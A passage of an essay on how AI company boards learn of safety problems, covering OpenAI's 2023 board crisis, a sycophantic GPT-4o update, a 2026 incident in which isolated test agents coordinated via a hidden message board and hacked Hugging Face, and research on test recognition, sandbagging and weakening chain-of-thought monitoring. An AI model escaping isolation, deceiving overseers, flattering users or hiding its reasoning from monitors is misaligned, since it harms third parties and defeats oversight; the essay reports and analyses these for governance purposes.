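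The last charge matters most for safety, but it is hard to check because Toner gave few details. Some came out in the spring of 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Directors depend on executives for information, so a false statement to Murati could have reached the board through someone who believed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the use of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it was one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

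Toner, one of the directors, testified that the board's decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist, told her his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

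By then, almost a year had passed since the launch of ChatGPT. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, quotes Toner as saying she wasn't surprised that nobody had told her about the launch, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Her remark supports the charge that Altman kept directors uninformed, but it also suggests that they had become used to it. They could have asked for notice of every release, or for regular meetings with safety staff without Altman present. The public record doesn't show how hard they tried. Toner's explanation is that Altman always had an excuse that made their worries seem smaller (Fortune, 2024).

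Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy, and disagreed with witnesses who had called him dishonest. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, had earlier said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He pointed to a review the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In its summary of the review, OpenAI wrote that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, but that their decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

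WilmerHale and Toner could both be right. Directors can stop trusting their chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But the chief executive is the board's main source of information, and if directors can't trust what he says about safety processes, they can't be sure those processes work. That was Toner's complaint. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Musk lost his case, but he had sued over OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the result doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with the board.

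The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, one of Musk's expert witnesses, how a board should respond if, as alleged, Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that. His answer applies even if the model harmed no one, because a chief executive who skips a review still deprives the board of its only check on the next model.

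The dismissal changed the board more than it changed the management. Sutskever testified that he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise it. At the Countess of Chester, the most persistent non-executive's remedy was to ask another question, which was too weak. OpenAI's directors chose a remedy too strong for them to sustain. The safety committee that OpenAI set up in 2024 has a remedy between the two. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays to two models and had delayed others by requesting more data, without any pushback. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain point out that outsiders don't know which models those were or what worried the committee.

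### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which the company is unusually frank about a decision that went wrong.

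Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work was yet part of its pre-launch checks, so it had no score for flattery to compare with the staff's concerns.

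OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks from testers, and decided to launch. Its account doesn't name the people who made that decision or mention the board. Directors probably didn't hear about the testers' doubts, since executives brief the safety committee on major releases and OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle.

NHS leaders made the same choice when they gave little weight to complaints that no figures supported. The favourable figures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. One change in the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users measured such ratings too. People often like being agreed with, so a more flattering model could easily do better in the trial. A manager who had asked how the results would look if something were wrong would have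 realised this.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The company had kept looking for problems after the launch and acted quickly when it found one. But it could have done a much easier check beforehand, by spending an afternoon asking the testers what felt wrong and then telling the model about a few terrible business plans to see whether it praised them.

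The new launch rules partly address this. OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the figures look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. But the promise sets no threshold for how much unease among testers should block a launch, so a manager in a hurry can still decide that a concern is too vague to delay a release.

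### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which could take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. But roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems.

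Staff had foreseen parts of this. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. |
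| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board. | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. | Security staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed within days. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
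| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the break-in. | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and admitted its part on 21 July. |

Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits what happened between May and July. One team had seen the message board and another group had to repair the damage. The second group could miss what the first knew without anyone concealing it. The security staff fixed the immediate fault. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, but the agents had a new one within days.

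The 27 June decision was a different kind of failure, because the responders had traced the alert to the message board and still let the test run. With faster reporting, they might have learned what the other team had seen in May, but that would not have helped if they thought agents passing notes to one another was just a curiosity.

OpenAI used automated monitors elsewhere to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. The company calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It had by then improved some of its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this estimate may overstate what the monitors would have caught in July.

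The public record doesn't show what OpenAI's directors saw. In July, after the break-in, OpenAI told reporters that the safety committee would oversee the company's review. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that nobody outside the company knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. The campaigners also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and its members are all part-time. If that is right, a director who wanted to know what had happened in May would have had to ask the managers whose response was in question.

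OpenAI also invited METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the week from 7 to 13 July. The opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), excludes the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation from its scope. METR could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but it had no mandate to find out what the company's leaders had known.

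Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the investigation was too narrow to count as independent. OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. The investigators took no payment, but they could not question the model chiefly responsible for the attack. With many records to read and little time, they relied on other OpenAI models, including one that had played a small part in the attack. One summary by these models did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate. Even so, bad news was now being passed upwards partly by an AI system, and its summary understated the problem much as a person's might.

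Some of the commenters' complaints are a little unfair, because OpenAI first agreed to two days and let the investigators return twice when they needed more data. The Royal College team at the Countess of Chester also had two days, and directors there expected it to uncover any issues. OpenAI's directors would make the same mistake if they treated METR's report as a judgment of the company's management.

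OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when somebody had to find a reason to stop the test. Thirlwall recommended much the same reversal for managers who hear that a colleague may be harming patients. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who may restart it.

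The board also changed when Paul Christiano joined its safety committee in September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who says this in public is unlikely to be easily reassured, though he will still depend on the company for information.

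Other events cast doubt on how welcome bad news was at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year in a similar way, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR or to the incident.

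Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons. But the three wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak", which can happen even if the company's reasons were good. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to avoid outside investigators. A board that relies on those investigators ought to find out whether staff are avoiding them.

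In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, it could uncover documents that show what executives and directors knew in May and June.

### Pauses, a shelved model and their critics

After the break-in, leaders at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, its main rival, slowed some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused a late stage of training for the newest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The company said this was expensive and delayed its research.

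Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for the pause but objected to its timing. In its safety policy, OpenAI had said it would set out safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level of risk. But its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level for hacking while the company was still working them out. OpenAI restarted the big training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the incident.

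A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Stopping was a marked change from 27 June, when staff let a test continue after a comparable warning. But a model had got out again within weeks of the company's work to prevent it, which raises uncomfortable doubts about how well the first pause worked.

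OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is a better example of leaders acting on bad news before anyone outside was hurt. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do. With GPT-4o, the company had overruled its testers because the figures were good. Shelving Astra required less judgement because the figures were bad, but it meant losing a major release.

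The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A director would have wanted to know whether the developers had found the cause of the deception or had only trained the model until it passed. There is no public record of what the safety committee asked, or of whether the committee or the executives decided to shelve the earlier model.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said that its models too had hacked real-world systems during tests before release, Axios reports. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.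 Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's directors asked for the delay, approved it or simply heard about it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors kept going. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

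The statement and Amodei's announcement were twelve days apart. The dates alone can't confirm a sceptic's suspicion that Anthropic was managing its reputation, because a company would need some time to plan a delay of this kind. The statement is also better evidence about Anthropic's strategy than about its directors, because a board could search diligently for faults in its models and still approve a race that the signatories think reckless.

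Other critics think such steps are too small to matter. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a serious objection to the claim that the delay gives society much more time to prepare. The delay could still have been worthwhile for security, because a company can repair many faults in its own systems in six weeks if it uses the time for that.

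In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). It is reasonable in general to suspect the companies of acting in their own interests, because firms that all slow down together can save money without losing customers to one another. That suspicion fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, since OpenAI gave up a release on its own while its rivals could keep selling theirs.

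The Next Web's article on OpenAI's reorganised risk team is more generous to the company, pointing out that it disclosed how its agents had escaped and that it slowed down in August, when it had easier options. But Hugging Face had already reported the failure to the police, so publicising it is weaker evidence of openness than publicising a failure nobody else had noticed. OpenAI also stayed quiet about the German wiki.

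### Judging leaders after the event

Anyone reading today about the 27 June alert knows what happened a fortnight later. People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people accounts of unfamiliar events. Those who knew the outcome rated it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

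The testers' doubts about GPT-4o illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a company releases 40 updates, of which four are bad. Its testers feel uneasy about three of the four bad ones, and also about nine of the 36 good ones, because any change in tone can seem odd at first. They have then been uneasy 12 times and right three times:

chance that an update is bad, if testers are uneasy = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

In this example, managers deciding whether to launch have a warning that is wrong three times out of four. If the launch goes badly and investigators find that testers had sensed the problem, the managers will seem to have ignored people who knew. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't calculate the real rate.

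Even after allowing for hindsight, leaders deserve criticism for failing to make a quick check that the evidence justified, whatever happened next. In this example, a 25% chance of a bad update would be too low to justify abandoning it, but easily high enough to justify two days of further questions. The managers would be wrong to launch without checking even if the update turned out to be one of the nine good ones.

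The responders of 27 June are harder to judge. They may have dealt with hundreds of harmless alerts that year, and an investigator working backwards from the break-in will see only the one that mattered. But this alert was unusual, because they had already traced it to agents that were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. A fair way to assess their decision would be to mix the alert with a random sample of others, remove the outcomes, and ask experienced engineers who had not followed the story which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would have let this test run, the company needed a better rule more than better staff.

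Good outcomes distort judgement too. If OpenAI's agents had solved their tasks in early July and left Hugging Face alone, the on-call staff might have earned praise for not overreacting, and the message board might have become an amusing story. Nobody would have called the company's leaders comfort-seeking, even though they would have known just as little.

Pauses are just as easy to misread, because the announcement is the same whether leaders found a weakness themselves, a regulator or journalist found it first, or they stopped to look responsible. It helps to ask what the leaders knew before they stopped, who had looked for it, and whether anything they learned during the pause changed their plans. On the first two questions, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks better than the August pause, which followed a break-in that Hugging Face had announced before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

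Anthropic's delay will be easier to assess in January. If the company finds its security still isn't good enough and keeps waiting, that will be fairly strong evidence that the delay depended on what it discovered. If training starts on time, that may be because the security work went well, but outsiders could only judge this if they knew what result would have made Anthropic wait longer.

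## Why AI safety test results can look better than the system is

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its test results were bad. Good results are harder for directors to interpret, because they can come from a safe model or from a weak test. Hospital boards face a similar difficulty when every indicator on their dashboard is green. Unlike a count of infections, though, an AI test can also mislead because the model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

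### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a puzzle with one right answer or a password left in plain view. A model that notices them may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, and its score will then make it look safer than it is.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

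The question itself is a hint, though, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider the possibility. Some models do consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, about Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own, the model reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that stated awareness of being tested had risen from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimums.

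Anthropic now also uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's November system card linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A director therefore can't tell from the 43% how much to discount the other scores.

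The correction could be large. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured failure rate is 1%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The board sees a fivefold improvement, but the failure rate for customers is still 2%.

The effect of test awareness could also be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals that go with test awareness, so the effect probably differs from model to model. Awareness can also make a score worse than it should be, if a model misbehaves because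 it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

An AI model may behave more carefully when it is being tested, just as a nurse may wash her hands more carefully while an auditor watches. Counting infected wounds avoids this problem, because a wound looks the same whoever is watching. A hospital can therefore check its hand-washing audit against the month's infections, most of which come from care that nobody observed. Before a model's release, an AI company has no comparable record of harm to customers.

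### Tests that don't try hard enough

In tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, a low score is reassuring. A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers did too little to draw it out. Drawing out an ability, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing better instructions, giving the model tools, and letting it try again.

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20. A tester who allows a single attempt has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. After one failed attempt, the first tester could honestly report that the model failed. A company that wants to release the model could honestly report the same result, and would have little incentive to pay for the other 49 attempts.

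OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that can run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours. Results also depend on how questions are worded. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, they found that a fixed set had understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models.

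A low score is therefore difficult to use unless the board knows how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what AI can do, calls for researchers to report the exact model version and how they elicited its capabilities, and a board paper could easily include both.

Models might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models could sometimes do this when told to, but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. That finding dates from December 2025, several generations of models ago. For now, the better-established reason to distrust a low score is that testers may not have tried hard enough.

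### Safety scores that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and −100% the reverse. These are some of their results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

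| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of about 82%. A company that showed its board only the first three benchmarks could report progress on safety every time it trained a bigger model, even if nobody had worked on safety. Bigger models also tended to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for misrepresenting gains from bigger models as safety progress, though a company can easily do this unintentionally.

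A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. Someone who asks an AI model about a drug dose is safer if the model gets its facts right, whatever made it accurate. But several of the benchmarks whose scores rose with capability resemble ethics exams, and we can't tell from a nurse's ethics exam how she treats a confused patient on a night shift.

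*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later found a wider problem. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. One common measure, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to detect social bias, but its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so a director who sees a good score may mistake careful reading for a lack of bias.

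Weak models can also look safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so the model may have lacked the skill to do much damage. On R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as safe, the worst result of the 18 models.

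R-Judge's headline score has a flaw of its own. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives no direct credit for clearing harmless ones. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*) = (2 × 0.527) ÷ 1.527 = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Any system that always raises an alarm would do well under the same rule.

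*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability by much more than added capability would predict. A board needs benchmarks that can distinguish safety gains from capability gains, but the company usually chooses which ones the board sees. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which researchers and developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

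### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and that reasoning may reveal a plan to conceal a mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies and AISI, described such monitoring as a unique opportunity but warned that it might be fragile.

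Later research has supported the warning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and called that good news for monitoring. That November, its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was much less reassuring. It found that better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what they do write. The researchers admit that their measures are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

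OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring, so it had little to gain from the finding. Outsiders agree with the finding. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that better pretraining increases unwritten reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

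凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving things out of their reasoning, but it tested this only by instructing them to do so and did not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

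On a dashboard, this loss of visibility can look like an improvement. Suppose a model tries to hide a mistake 500 times a month, and its reasoning reveals this in 80% of cases. The monitor reports 400 attempts. The next model tries just as often, but its reasoning reveals only 40% of the attempts, so the monitor reports 200 and the problem appears to the board to have halved. Falls can seem to decline in the same way when nurses stop filling in forms. AISI treats its own counts of models cheating in tests as lower limits because its monitor may miss some.

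### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests of whether an agent will delete files it should keep, and the agent passes every one. By the rule of three, which also applied to the blood transfusions, the failure rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, that allows for:

0.03% × 10,000,000 = 3,000 failures a day

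The true number may be far lower, but someone should ask how much harm 3,000 deletions a day would do. They would be a nuisance if the files were duplicate photographs and a disaster if they were patients' records.

Even the figure of 3,000 is a limit only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the real tasks are long jobs in which the agent works through an old, badly labelled archive, and that the testers never thought of these. If the agent deletes something important in 5% of them, it fails 5,000 times a day:

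10,000,000 × 1% × 5% = 5,000

All 10,000 tests could still show no problems. Evaluation awareness also breaks the assumption, because a test and a real task are different situations for a model that can tell them apart.

Independence and careful checking matter as much here as they did for the transfusions. If the company wrote 100 scenarios and ran each 100 times, but the result depends mainly on the scenario, it has tested only 100 situations, and the limit is nearer 3% than 0.03%. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles. A director can ask how many different scenarios the company used and who checked the grader.

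### What a public dashboard leaves out

In May 2025 OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page showing its models' scores on four families of safety tests. It is easy to conclude more from each score than it supports.

| Family of tests | What the score measures | What a director could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Whether the model avoids complying with requests for things like hateful content or illicit advice | The model won't cause harm. |
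| Jailbreaks | Whether it withstands prompts meant to get round its safety training | Attackers can't get round it. |
| Hallucinations | How often it makes factual errors | It tells the truth about its own work. |
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether it gives the right priority to three classes of instructions | It will stay within its authority when it acts alone. |

The jailbreak score is probably the easiest to misread, because real attackers invent new prompts when the old ones stop working. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations. That is a real improvement, but an expert who stopped after an hour might have reported perfect protection. With more time, AISI's experts found some way round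 the safeguards of every system they tested.

The hallucination score has a narrower gap, because a model can answer factual questions well and still report that a task succeeded when it has just deleted the wrong file. None of the four families of tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic GPT-4o update only weeks earlier.

Publishing the scores was useful because outsiders can compare models and notice when a result gets worse. OpenAI's directors can presumably see much more than the public page. But such a page can be out of date, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported at the launch that the company should update it regularly. A director who reads such a page needs to check that the scores are for the model customers are using.

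A summary in words can mislead as easily as a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", where the previous rating had been "very low". Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The company deserves credit for changing the rating, but a director who saw only the latest one would not have known that the assessment had worsened.

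### The advantage of cheap tests

AI companies can answer much of this by pointing out that their systems are far easier to test than a hospital ward. A million tests without a failure would lower the limit in the earlier example from 3,000 failures a day to 30. The hospital that gives 20,000 transfusions a year would need 50 years to check a million. A mistake in any of those transfusions could also kill a patient, while a mistake in a properly isolated AI test harms nobody.

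Outsiders can also run many of the tests, whereas a hospital could not let strangers repeat its audits on the same patients. Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, so their 53 models may have given nearly three million answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* is the work of five researchers with no institution behind them, who tested up to 22 models over the internet. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets it uses to test whether a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

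The reply is strong if the worry is that the results are due to chance. It is much weaker if all the tests share a fault. A model that recognises 10,000 scenarios as tests will probably recognise a million similar ones, and the board will then have a very precise estimate of how the model behaves only when it recognises a test.

But because AI tests are easy to repeat, companies can also look for such faults by running the same model through the same scenario twice, changing only the clues that it is a test, and comparing what it does. A ward manager can't ask a nurse to repeat a shift with no memory of the auditor. Since AI companies can make this comparison much more easily, their directors have less excuse for accepting a safety score without it.

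## How an AI company's board could look for problems

A director who wants a safety test run twice, once without the clues, has to get someone at the company to run it. Directors come late in OpenAI's process. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee could learn a lot by asking to see every rejected recommendation on the day the leaders reject it, because a summary of test results would probably leave out these disagreements.

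### Power over the company and knowledge of it

Anthropic has a group of outsiders who choose directors and advise the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had become a trustee.

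Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on it. An English hospital trust could not copy this arrangement because its chair must be independent. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent.

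A vacant seat can leave the Trust without a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October, before the share sale. The Trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so until the Trust filled the seat, he would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

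Critics have long suspected that the Trust is weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule it and that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust agreement is still private. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

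These criticisms are fair, but they concern power, and a powerful board can still be unaware of problems. OpenAI's directors had enough power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but they had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees would be in a similar position if they could replace four directors but heard about a dangerous model from a newspaper. An essay by thesythesis.ai in *The Filing* reports that the Trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports. If so, that ability may matter as much for safety as the Trust's votes.

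### Auditors who answer to the board

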